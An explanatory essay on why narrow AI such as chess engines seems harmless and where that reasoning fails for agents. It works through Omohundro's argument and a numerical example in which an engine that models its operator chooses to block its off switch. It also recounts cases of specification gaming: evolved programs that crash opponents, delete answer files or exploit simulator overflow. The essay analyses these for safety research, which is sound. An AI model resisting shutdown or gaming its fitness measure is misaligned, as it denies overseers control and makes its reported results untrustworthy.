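# Why narrow AI systems seem harmless, and where that reasoning fails for AI agents

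## What a narrow system is and why it seems safe

A narrow AI system performs one task or a few closely similar ones. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples, and contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. A narrow program can be far better than any person at its task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early example. Programs for Go and shogi followed, and computers had surpassed people at arithmetic long before.

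The gap in chess has become very wide. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, a rating based on their game results. A lead of *d* points predicts an average score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish, one of the leading chess engines, at about 3700. Its lead of about 818 points over Carlsen's peak rating gives it an expected score of about 0.99 per game.

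Hardly anyone fears chess programs, even though the best ones are strong players, plan ahead and make moves people can't predict, so something else must explain why they are harmless. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that anyone who could predict a top program's moves would be able to beat it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay on how AI should pursue human aims, writes that a chess program "plans very well". Aguirre suggests separating a system's scope (the domains it works in), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results. A chess program's results are unpredictable, but its scope and behaviour are predictable because it only plays chess. With general-purpose AI, Aguirre argues, all three can be unpredictable.

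### The terms, on a game board

A *narrow system* is a system built for one bounded task, however well it performs that task. The chess engine Stockfish is a narrow system and would remain one at any rating.

A chess program playing White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game. Those moves are its *action space*, the set of actions it can take at that step. An action space is *closed* when known rules fix every action and its effects in advance, as the rules of chess do. A system's *objective* is the quantity people build or train it to increase, such as a chess program's chance of winning. Its *world model* is what it uses internally to predict the effects of an action. A chess program's world model covers the 64 squares, the pieces on them and the opponent's possible replies. Another system's world model might also include the machine it runs on, its operators and the society around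 them.

*Planning* means choosing an action by its expected effect on later steps as well as the next one. A program that gives up a knight to force checkmate four moves later is planning. A system's *horizon* is how far ahead it plans, and even Stockfish's is limited. The post on Stockfish shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can tell at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until its search comes close enough to the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without progress.

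An *instrumental goal* is a goal pursued because it helps to achieve another goal. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* compares chess programs with possible future AI. Its examples of instrumental goals in chess are controlling the centre, gaining space and restricting the opponent's options, each of which makes winning more likely.

The word *agent* is harder to define, because researchers use it in wider and stricter senses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out seven definitions from computer science, the widest of which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Russell accepts a definition that wide and counts thermostats as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "AI agent" only for systems that adaptively carry out complex tasks, use tools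 and need little or no human oversight. A workable middle definition is any system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result, in pursuit of a task. A Go program is an agent in this sense, because it reads the position, places a stone and receives the opponent's reply. Some narrow systems are therefore agents, so a Go program's harmlessness can't be explained by saying that it isn't one.

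### Narrow in skill and narrow in reach

People use "narrow" for two different properties, and chess programs happen to have both. A system is narrow in skill if it is good at only one thing, and narrow in reach if it can affect only one thing, or very little. Much of the reassurance people take from the word depends on narrow reach, but most definitions of narrow AI, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are about skill.

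Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality and efficacy separately, each from 0 to 5. The generality scale runs from a system with no application, through one that masters a single game, to one that can do every human cognitive task. Efficacy is a system's causal effect on its environment, and its grade depends on how much control the system has and what kind of environment it acts in. A system that only observes gets 0, and one with constrained control inside a simulation gets 1. The grade rises by a point for each step up in control, from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive, and for each step in environment, from a simulation to a setting where people carry out the effects to the physical world. They then grade four systems, including DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car.

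| System | Generality (skill) | Efficacy (reach) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, conversation only | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 |

AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy despite its mastery of Go, because it can affect only the outcome of games. The car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores two levels higher for efficacy. These grades are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a first heuristic that might also need to account for speed, scale and reversibility. Scale could change the comparison considerably, since a chatbot with millions of users may change more in the world than one car does. But the case for grading generality and efficacy separately does not depend on the exact numbers.

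The same underlying model can also move up the efficacy scale without becoming more skilled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that its profile may vary hugely with the environment and the tools developers give it, such as a browser that it operates by writing commands. Its reach therefore depends partly on its setting and can't be judged from the program alone.

Strength is a separate property from both. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance, generality and autonomy on different scales. Its table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), has a cell for "Superhuman Narrow AI", systems that outperform every human at a clearly scoped task. Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both in that cell because they are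 alike in strength and breadth. But the table has no axis to show that biologists can act on a predicted protein in a laboratory, while a chess move leads only to another chess position.

### Three grounds for calling a narrow system harmless

The usual reasons for thinking a chess engine harmless come down to three claims, each of which a concrete case could refute:

1. The action space is closed.
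2. The system has no model of the world outside its task.
3. The system has no *instrumental reach*: its actions cannot obtain things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power, access or continued operation.

In chess, it is easy to check that the action space is closed. A move consists of a starting square and a destination square, so 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs cover everything a program could play, apart from the choice of a new piece when a pawn reaches the far side. A person could read the whole list. The list of moves can be short even when the number of positions is enormous. Go has about 10^170 positions by Russell's figure, but a Go program only ever picks one of 361 points or passes. A language model that writes a hundred words from a vocabulary of ten thousand has 10^400 possible outputs, too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

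However, a short list of possible actions does not make an action space closed. A controller that can only open or shut a floodgate has two actions, but their effects depend on the river and on who lives downstream. An action space is closed only if the rules cover all the consequences of every output.

Establishing what a program represents is harder. In a comment under *chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that AlphaGo's model describes only the Go board and the opponent's possible replies, and that it would learn almost nothing about an opponent from the moves. The reader also cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AlphaGo had 8.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which leaves little room for anything elaborate. The post itself argues that training rewards only good moves, so any part of the network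 that dealt with the wider world would waste computation.

There is also some direct evidence that a chess system represents only chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without human games and beat Stockfish in 2017. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, recounts that researchers who looked inside its network found quantities much like those that human players work out. Material balance appeared early in training, and subtler ideas such as mobility and king safety appeared later, all of which concern the board. The network also held many quantities that people could not interpret, so inspection cannot prove that it represents nothing beyond chess. The better argument is that it was trained only on chess positions and results.

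A system's instrumental reach depends on what it can keep after its task ends. A chess program gains space, material and safer squares for its king during a game, but it loses all of them when the game ends. The LessWrong post lists things that a program that really aimed to win might do but a chess program never does, such as seeking out extra games or baiting weaker opponents into mistakes. To refute the claim that some other system lacks instrumental reach, it would be enough to find a series of actions that leaves the system with more money, computing power or access than it had before, or makes it harder to switch off.

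These claims can fail separately. A system might have a detailed model of its operators but be unable to act in any way that affects them. Conversely, an auction-bidding bot commits real money without needing to understand what money is for, and *Keep the Future Human* places such bots among the least problematic kinds of AI, along with AlphaGo.

### The ground that usually goes unstated

The rules of chess also define exactly what counts as winning, and if the programmers get something wrong, the program just loses a game.

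Russell writes that AI has followed a "standard model" since its beginnings, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. If people leave something out, a highly capable machine will still pursue the incomplete objective, and may take steps in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and look for evidence of it in human behaviour. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off.

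In this scheme, fixed objectives are an extreme special case. Russell accepts them only where we can reasonably suppose that people can specify the relevant human aims completely and correctly "within the machine's scope of action". Russell says they "may be appropriate" for artificial puzzles and games, and contrasts these with medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers are not known at the start.

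A narrow system seems safe largely because its scope of action is limited. "Win the game" is a complete objective for a program that can only make legal moves. If the same program could also control the chess clock, the objective would be incomplete, because it doesn't rule out tampering with the opponent's time. An objective that is safe in one setting may therefore be unsafe in another where the system can do more.

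Whether or not a chess program's objective is complete, mistakes in it do little damage. A program that valued bishops too highly would lose more often, and its programmers would correct it.

### From chess engines to stronger AI

Many people conclude from this history that stronger AI need not do harm, because superhuman engines have been around for decades and have done none. This is a sound reply to the claim that high ability is dangerous in itself, for which one harmless superhuman system would be enough. But the argument extends to other systems only if they meet several conditions. The effects of their actions would have to stay within known rules, their models of the world would have to cover only the task, and nothing they gained could be useful outside it. People would also have to be able to state the objective in full, or at least to tolerate the mistakes. Chess engines have met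 all of these conditions, so their record contains no example of what happens when one is missing.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* and the forum post excerpted from it draw a different lesson from chess, that intelligence has limits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any cognitive task.) AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, and it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. By a rough calculation from ratings, it would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. The post predicts that an AGI would also work within familiar constraints, so its advice on making paperclips would resemble what good managers already do. One commenter objects that this conclusion depends on the choice of game. A person can draw against a perfect machine at noughts and crosses, but chess leaves more room for strategy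 and Go leaves even more, so extending the series to the real world may lead to a different conclusion.

The post on Stockfish uses similar evidence to argue nearly the opposite. Stockfish misjudges positions that beginners understand, yet it beats everybody, so an AI with obvious gaps in its abilities might still win a contest with humanity for control of the future.

The LessWrong post argues that many different objectives would produce the same legal chess moves, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the wider world. Training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few. A reader replies that the worry was always about a system whose domain is the real world, where it would be as relentless as the chess engine Stockfish is among legal moves. The response is that all AI trains in somewhat narrow domains, because no training environment is as complex as the world.

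## The chess engine

A chess engine is a program that receives a position and returns a move. Stockfish doesn't draw a board, so people usually run it with a second program that does. The two exchange lines of text in a format called the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). The specification from ShredderChess limits all communication to text commands over standard input and output, channels that any program can use. One command gives Stockfish a position and another starts the search, usually with a limit on time or depth, according to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*. Stockfish replies with "bestmove" followed by a move such as e2e4, which moves the pawn in front of White's king forward two squares. The board program reads this line and moves the piece.

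### From a position to a move

To choose a move, the engine lists the legal moves, searches the positions that could follow, scores them and compares the results. Stockfish's FAQ introduces the search with a simple method called minimax, in which White tries to make the score as high as possible and Black tries to make it as low as possible. Suppose White can either capture a bishop or castle, and Black has two possible replies to each. After the capture, one reply leaves White two pawns ahead and the other leaves White a pawn behind. After castling, the replies leave White ahead by 0.5 or 0.3 of a pawn. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so the engine scores the capture at −1 and castling at 0.3, and it castles.

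It then repeats the search, going one half-move (a move by one side) deeper each time, until it reaches its limit. In one example from the command guide, a user starts an open-ended search from the opening position. At depth 1, Stockfish has examined 20 positions, one for each legal move, and its first choice is e2e4. As the search deepens, the first choice switches several times between e2e4 and d2d4, and once to a knight move. When the user types "stop", Stockfish has searched for 184 milliseconds and examined 45,531 positions, and it returns e2e4.

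A full search soon becomes impossible. With 30 moves available at each turn, eight half-moves lead to 30^8, or about 656 billion, final positions. The release notes for Stockfish 18 give a speed of over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. At 500 million per second, checking all the final positions would take about 22 minutes. So the engine discards most of the tree. It drops branches that look poor, searches others less deeply, and follows forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. The FAQ estimates that Stockfish 15.1 at depth 50 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move, or roughly 640 million positions (1.5^50). As a result, it overlooks some short checkmates that a full search would find.

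Most branches end long before checkmate, so the engine needs a way to score an unfinished game. Stockfish uses a neural network for this. Its developers scale the score so that 1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means both sides have the same chance. They trained the network in Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, on hundreds of billions of positions.

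AlphaZero follows the same outline by different means. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position *s* and produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of how the game will end, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The program plays out several hundred or more short simulations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high *p*, and that have led to positions with a high *v*. AlphaZero values a move by the average *v* of the positions it has visited after that move, whereas Stockfish values a move by the opponent's best reply. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

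The network starts with random parameters and learns only from games against itself. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the game's actual result and **π** is the set of move probabilities that the search produced. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. After training for nine hours on 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It lost some games to Stockfish in a separate set that started from common human openings.

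### Why the action space is closed

In the discussion under *chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, says chess systems are safe because their action space is very small. Anyone can list every possible output in advance and check whether any of them could kill everybody.

That check would work for chess because the rules guarantee that any legal move in any position leads to another position of the same game. The length of the list doesn't matter. AlphaZero chooses among 4,672 encoded moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, but shogi is no more dangerous. The number of positions is far larger than the number of moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games,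 puts it at 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. Nobody could check what an engine would do in each position, but the guarantee makes that unnecessary. It would hold just as well if a piece could jump between any two squares of a board with a million squares, even though the list would then have about a trillion moves, far too many to read.

Engines also enforce the rules in their code. AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to every encoded move, including illegal ones. The program then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, so AlphaZero never plays an illegal move or gets rewarded for one, however long it trains.

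The forum post agrees that the number of outputs is the wrong criterion and proposes the narrowness of the training environment instead. On this view, a language model that learned chess might become very good at it without acquiring any desire to win. This is a claim about what a system would try to do. The argument for the chess engine's safety doesn't have to settle whether the engine "wants" anything, because a closed action space limits what it can do regardless of what it would try.

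The guarantee also depends on what receives the engine's output. The text "e2e4" moves a pawn only because a chess program reads it. If someone connected the engine to a betting account instead, the rules of chess would not limit the output's effects.

Stockfish also does a few things that the rules of chess don't describe. It can log its messages to a file if the user turns that option on. According to its FAQ, an illegal position may crash it, and since version 19 it has checked its input more strictly and shut down when it finds an error. These are side effects of running the program, and the search never compares them as options. A bug might make Stockfish fail, but Stockfish would not select the bug as a way to win, because it selects only among legal moves.

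### An exact model of the board

A chess engine has a world model, but only of the game. The second ground is only that a narrow system has no model of the world outside its task, though people sometimes shorten it to the false claim that "a chess engine has no world model". Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which the program uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game is over and to score the result. Stockfish has a debugging command that counts every position it can reach by legal moves to a given depth. Both programs predict the effects of moves without error, which hardly any system that acts in the physical world can do for its actions. They don't know which reply an opponent will choose, but every possible reply is a legal move, and the model covers all of those.

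The input to AlphaZero's network consists of 119 grids of 64 squares. For each of the last eight positions, some record where each side's six kinds of piece stand and whether the position has occurred before. The rest give the side to move, the number of moves so far, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. None of the grids contains any information about the computer, the people who run it or how they could stop it.

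Stockfish also receives a little information about things off the board. The board program can send it the number of milliseconds left on each player's clock, and a setting makes it allow for network delays. This information amounts to a handful of numbers, which the engine uses to limit its search. Stated accurately, the second ground is therefore that a chess engine has no model of the machine it runs on or of its operators.

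The model of the board is enough to produce instrumental goals. In older versions of Stockfish, experts wrote these goals in by hand. Stockfish's *General terms* lists material, pawn structure, king safety and mobility among the things the old scoring rules rewarded. The developers removed those rules in August 2023 because they were about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of technical notes. The network works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces.

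AlphaZero is a better illustration, because its developers didn't program it to value a queen more than a pawn. Training rewarded only the final result. The side with more material usually wins, so the estimate *v* rises with extra material. The program therefore collects material, but sacrifices it when doing so leads to a higher *v*. This makes material an instrumental goal for AlphaZero, but only within the game.

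More computing power would also help an engine win. Stockfish can use up to 1,024 processor threads, and the FAQ advises users who want the strongest play to give it nearly all the threads their computer has. The number of threads and the amount of memory are settings that the engine changes only when it receives a command through the text channel. Stockfish would therefore benefit from one of the resources that people fear an advanced AI might seize, but it does nothing to get more of it because its search covers only chess moves, none of which can add computing power.

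### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) to refute the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, where an earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

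The argument starts from a system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal. Those actions could include changing its own software. The system has a reason to improve itself, since a faster algorithm would improve all its later play. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a change to the goal would make its future self work for something else. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them and no built-in reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

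Omohundro (2016) later reduced each of these steps to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The one about the off switch is that if the system's goal is to play good chess, and "being turned off means that you play no ...", then it should try to stay on. Omohundro thought a nine-year-old could follow this, and was surprised by how many experts objected.

The inference depends on three assumptions. The system must have an available action that would keep it running. Its model must predict both the switch-off and the effect of that action. And its objective must give weight to future play. Stockfish meets none of these conditions. Its moves can't affect the off switch, and its model doesn't include one. Its score evaluates the current position, so future games add nothing to it. When the board program signals a new game, the engine clears everything it stored from the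 previous search.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal "by taking actions in the world". A robot that meets this definition and has the goal of playing good chess would have a reason to protect its power supply. It would be a very different machine from Stockfish, even if it played the same moves.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 post by a Utrecht University researcher from the university's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, disputes the argument. It first objects that programs have no goals at all, because people define the search space and the algorithm for searching it, and the goals belong to those people. But its main objection holds even if we say, as people usually do, that a program "has" the goal of winning. According to the post, a program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space for which its designers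 defined it. More computing power therefore can't lead a chess program to strategies outside chess, because its goal doesn't apply to them.

This is right about Stockfish. Faster hardware lets the engine search the same tree more deeply, and the tree contains only chess positions. The post then considers a program whose search space includes tactics beyond the game. It treats this case as begging the question, but concedes that we could expect such a program to find the tactics Omohundro describes. It adds that if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

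This concession resolves most of the dispute. Omohundro describes a machine that can do things like block a switch or copy files, while the Utrecht author describes one that can only make chess moves. Both are right about the machines they describe. The record of real engines can't be used to choose between the two accounts, because both predict that a program limited to chess moves will only play chess.

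They still disagree about how a system might get from one kind to the other. In the talk, Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, would develop these drives through learning and self-improvement. A chess engine can't take the first step in that process, because changing its own code isn't a chess move. Stockfish does improve, by up to 44 Elo points between versions 18 and 19, but its developers make the improvements, test them over very large numbers of games and decide which to keep.

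Omohundro also doubted that barriers could help. He argued that if designers used the operating system to keep an intelligent program away from its own code, the program would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. That may be true of a system that searches over actions on a computer. Stockfish, however, searches only the legal chess moves its code generates, so there is no wider search to hold back and no forbidden option for the engine to work towards.

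The weak point of the Utrecht post is its last argument. Its author doubts that a "most general" search space, of the sort that human intelligence might need, makes sense or could be manageable. But a search space that covered chess moves and a single off switch would be enough for Omohundro's argument. Russell's condition for fixed objectives, that people can specify them completely within the machine's scope of action, also depends on whether that scope extends beyond the game.

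The MIRI employee who pointed to chess programs' small action space also says that no one at the institute expects enough optimisation to make a chess bot dangerous. The employee guesses that people who do believe this are stretching the term "chess bot" to cover systems such as ChatGPT, which can play chess but were trained very differently.

### Outside the game and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more general account of the difference. It describes two characters, the first of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can alter him.

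Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change. She has no fixed set of buttons. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can change herself and other things can change her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents in Alexei's position "dualistic" and agents in Emmy's "embedded".

The standard mathematics of choice fits Alexei. In it, the agent picks the action *a* for which some function *f*(*a*) is greatest. This assumes that each action has a definite result and that the agent is separate from the thing it acts on. A chess engine meets these conditions almost perfectly. The rules determine the result of every move, and minimax or tree search computes *f*(*a*), at least approximately.

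Physically, Stockfish is as embedded as anything else. It runs on a computer that uses electricity and that somebody can unplug. It is separate from the world only in its model, which includes nothing but the board. For most purposes that would be a serious defect, and Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of embedded agents because agents in the real world can't rely on such a separation. For safety it is an advantage, because the engine's calculations leave out the off switch.

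*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, shows how the assumption can fail. It discusses AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. An environment containing a second AIXI isn't among those the first considers, so the proofs that the first will do well no longer apply. Chess engines avoid this problem. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing itself, and its copy could only make moves that its model already covered.

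AIXI also shows that a dualistic agent need not be harmless. It can't represent its own hardware, but one of the environments it considers could contain a person who reads its outputs and cuts off its reward when they look suspicious. AIXI would then take that person into account when choosing its outputs. An agent can respond to an off switch without understanding that it is part of the world, as long as its model includes the switch as something that affects the score.

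### A worked example with an off switch

Suppose an engine whose objective is to win the game must choose between two moves. If play continues, move A wins with probability 0.90 and move B with probability 0.85.

In the first version, the engine models only the board. It compares 0.90 with 0.85 and plays A.

The second version also models an operator, who may stop the game. Perhaps A leads to a long, strange-looking position that makes people suspect a fault. The operator stops the game with probability 0.3 after A and 0.1 after B, and a stopped game doesn't count as a win. If *p* is the chance of winning when play continues and *s* is the chance of a stop, a move is now worth (1 − *s*) × *p*. That gives 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 for A and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 for B, so the engine plays B.

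The engine has made an ordinary legal move, but it chose the move partly for its effect on the operator. The rules of chess don't determine what the operator will do, so the action space is no longer closed, even though the list of possible moves is the same as before.

The third version adds the option to block the switch. Blocking always works, but it takes some effort away from the game and lowers the chance of winning by 0.05.

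| Option | Value if the model covers only the board | Value if the model includes the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Play B | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| Block the switch and play A | – | 0.85 |
| Block the switch and play B | – | 0.80 |

The engine blocks the switch and plays A because that option has the highest value in the last column. Its only objective is still to win this one game, but staying on has become an instrumental goal because it can't win a game that has been stopped. This is a numerical version of Omohundro's argument, and formal theorems on power-seeking extend the comparison to whole classes of objectives.

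The result depends on the numbers. Blocking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than 0.90 − 0.765 = 0.135. The engine would still block if blocking worked more than two-thirds of the time. If the operator stopped the game less than 15% of the time after A, the second version of the engine would go back to playing A.

How the designers score a stopped game also matters. Suppose a stopped game counts as a draw, worth half a point, and treat the winning chances as expected scores. A is then worth 0.78 and B 0.815, and blocking the switch and playing A is still best at 0.85. If a stopped game instead counts for exactly the score the engine could have expected by playing on, A is worth 0.90 again, and blocking the switch would lower the expected score by 0.05. The incentive to interfere comes from the difference in value between a stopped game and a continued one, and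 designers who know about this difference can in principle remove it.

If the operator is real, the first version of the engine does worse because it doesn't take the operator into account. It plays A and wins only 63% of its games, while the second version wins 76.5%. Anyone who judged the two by their results would prefer the second version, and a training process that rewards wins would also select for it.

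For that reason, a system could arrive at the second version's behaviour without explicitly modelling an operator or a switch. If an engine learns by trial and error from games in which the operator is present, it wins less often after A than after B, so training lowers the estimated value of A and raises the probability of B. The difference between 63% and 76.5% reaches two standard errors after about ninety games with each move, far fewer than the 44 million games on which AlphaZero trained. If the engine tried blocking the switch during training, the same process would reinforce that too.

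AlphaZero had no such operator, because its training games took place inside its own simulation of chess. But Silver and colleagues ended any game that exceeded a maximum number of moves and scored it as a draw, a limit that isn't in the rules of chess. The network's input included the number of moves so far. A losing side would probably score −1 if the game ran its normal course, but would score 0 if it reached the limit. Training therefore rewarded it for prolonging the game, which required only ordinary chess moves.

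## Two narrow programs whose effects left their domain

The rules of chess determine everything that a chess engine's moves can do. Two other narrow programs, a tic-tac-toe player from 1997 and a share-trading program from 2012, had as little information about the world as a chess engine has and no plan to affect it, but their effects went well beyond their tasks.

### The distant square

Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin ended in a tournament. Students wrote programs to play a kind of tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, where five in a row wins. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, as chess engines do, but one used a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, reports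 that this network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away.

No computer can store an infinite board, so the other programs stored part of it and enlarged that part to include each new move. The distant move made them enlarge it until they ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

The network could output such squares because its output units were exponential, so a modest change inside the network made an enormous difference to the coordinates. If a unit computes e^*x*, for example, an *x* of 2 gives a coordinate of about 7, and an *x* of 10 gives about 22,000. An opposing program that stored a square grid of that width, with one byte per square, would need about 485 million bytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer had in 1997. A program that stored only a list of the stones would have needed a few extra bytes and could have played on. The effect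 of the move therefore depended on how someone else had written the opposing program.

An evolutionary algorithm can find a trick like this without understanding it. It starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and scores each with a *fitness function*, a rule that stands in for what the researcher wants. It then copies the high scorers with small random changes and repeats. Suppose each network leaves copies in proportion to its wins, and one network in a hundred produces huge coordinates. If those networks win 90% of their games and the rest win 45%, their ratio to the rest doubles every generation. It grows from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven generations, which makes them the majority.

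The algorithm copies whatever came before a win, and a forfeit counted as a win, so this can happen without any network representing a computer's memory.

The network had no model of anything outside the game and gained nothing it could use after the match, so those two reasons for calling it harmless were correct. But it was wrong to assume that a move could only change the board.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

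*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar surprise in hardware. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but he wanted to do without one. He built a board with ten transistors that a computer could connect in different ways by setting electronic switches. An evolutionary algorithm varied the settings, and the computer measured how each physical circuit behaved.

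The fitness function, for any circuit with an average frequency *f* above 60 Hz (cycles per second), was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target, and the fraction equals 1 when the frequency doesn't vary. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only *a*, which rewarded any strong output, including noise. Layzell included this term because a network of transistors rarely starts to oscillate by chance, so evolution needed something easier to begin with.

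Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. The signals were apparently steady enough to earn a good score over the two thousandths of a second that the readings took.

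The experimenters chose the 60 Hz cut-off so that no circuit could earn credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, but they had no such rule for signals from the computers. Other circuits depended on nearby equipment in stranger ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them gave the current a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

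Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify in advance how each part of the surroundings can affect the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the other computers. This is a good reason to test programs in simulation, since a simulation closes off channels that nobody has considered. But a simulation is also a program, and it may not do what its programmers intended. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some of the evolved controllers applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number. The value rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

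In another case, the effects reached beyond the simulated problem to the computer's files. Researchers were using an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty programs, and the fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the fitness function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

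### Action spaces on paper and in practice

In the reference entry *Logical game*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses that term for a game as its rulebook describes it. In logical chess, the universe contains only a board and two players, and the rules are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player could also bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces when nobody is looking. A companion entry, *rich domain*, orders several domains from narrow to rich. It places real-world tic-tac-toe after logical Go and just before the human brain, even though tic-tac-toe has far simpler rules than Go.

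In practice, a program's action space includes every output it can produce and everything that happens when something receives that output, not just the moves and effects in the rulebook. In the 1997 tournament, naming a square placed a stone there, as the rules specified, but it also made another program allocate memory. Every square exists on an infinite board, so a referee who checked each move against the rules would have found nothing wrong, even with the distant moves that Lehman and colleagues call "non-existent". Showing that an action space is closed therefore requires examining the receiving programs as well as the rules.

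Taken literally, this standard would rule out every real machine. Yudkowsky points out that a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a pull on the Moon, and that only an imaginary game is indisputably a narrow domain. The companion entry is this strict because it concerns systems smarter than people, which might exploit the smallest loophole. For simpler programs, it matters more whether the extra effects influence which outputs are selected. A chess engine warms the room slightly, but the heat doesn't improve any move's score. In the tournament, a crash raised a network's score, so selection could favor networks that caused crashes.

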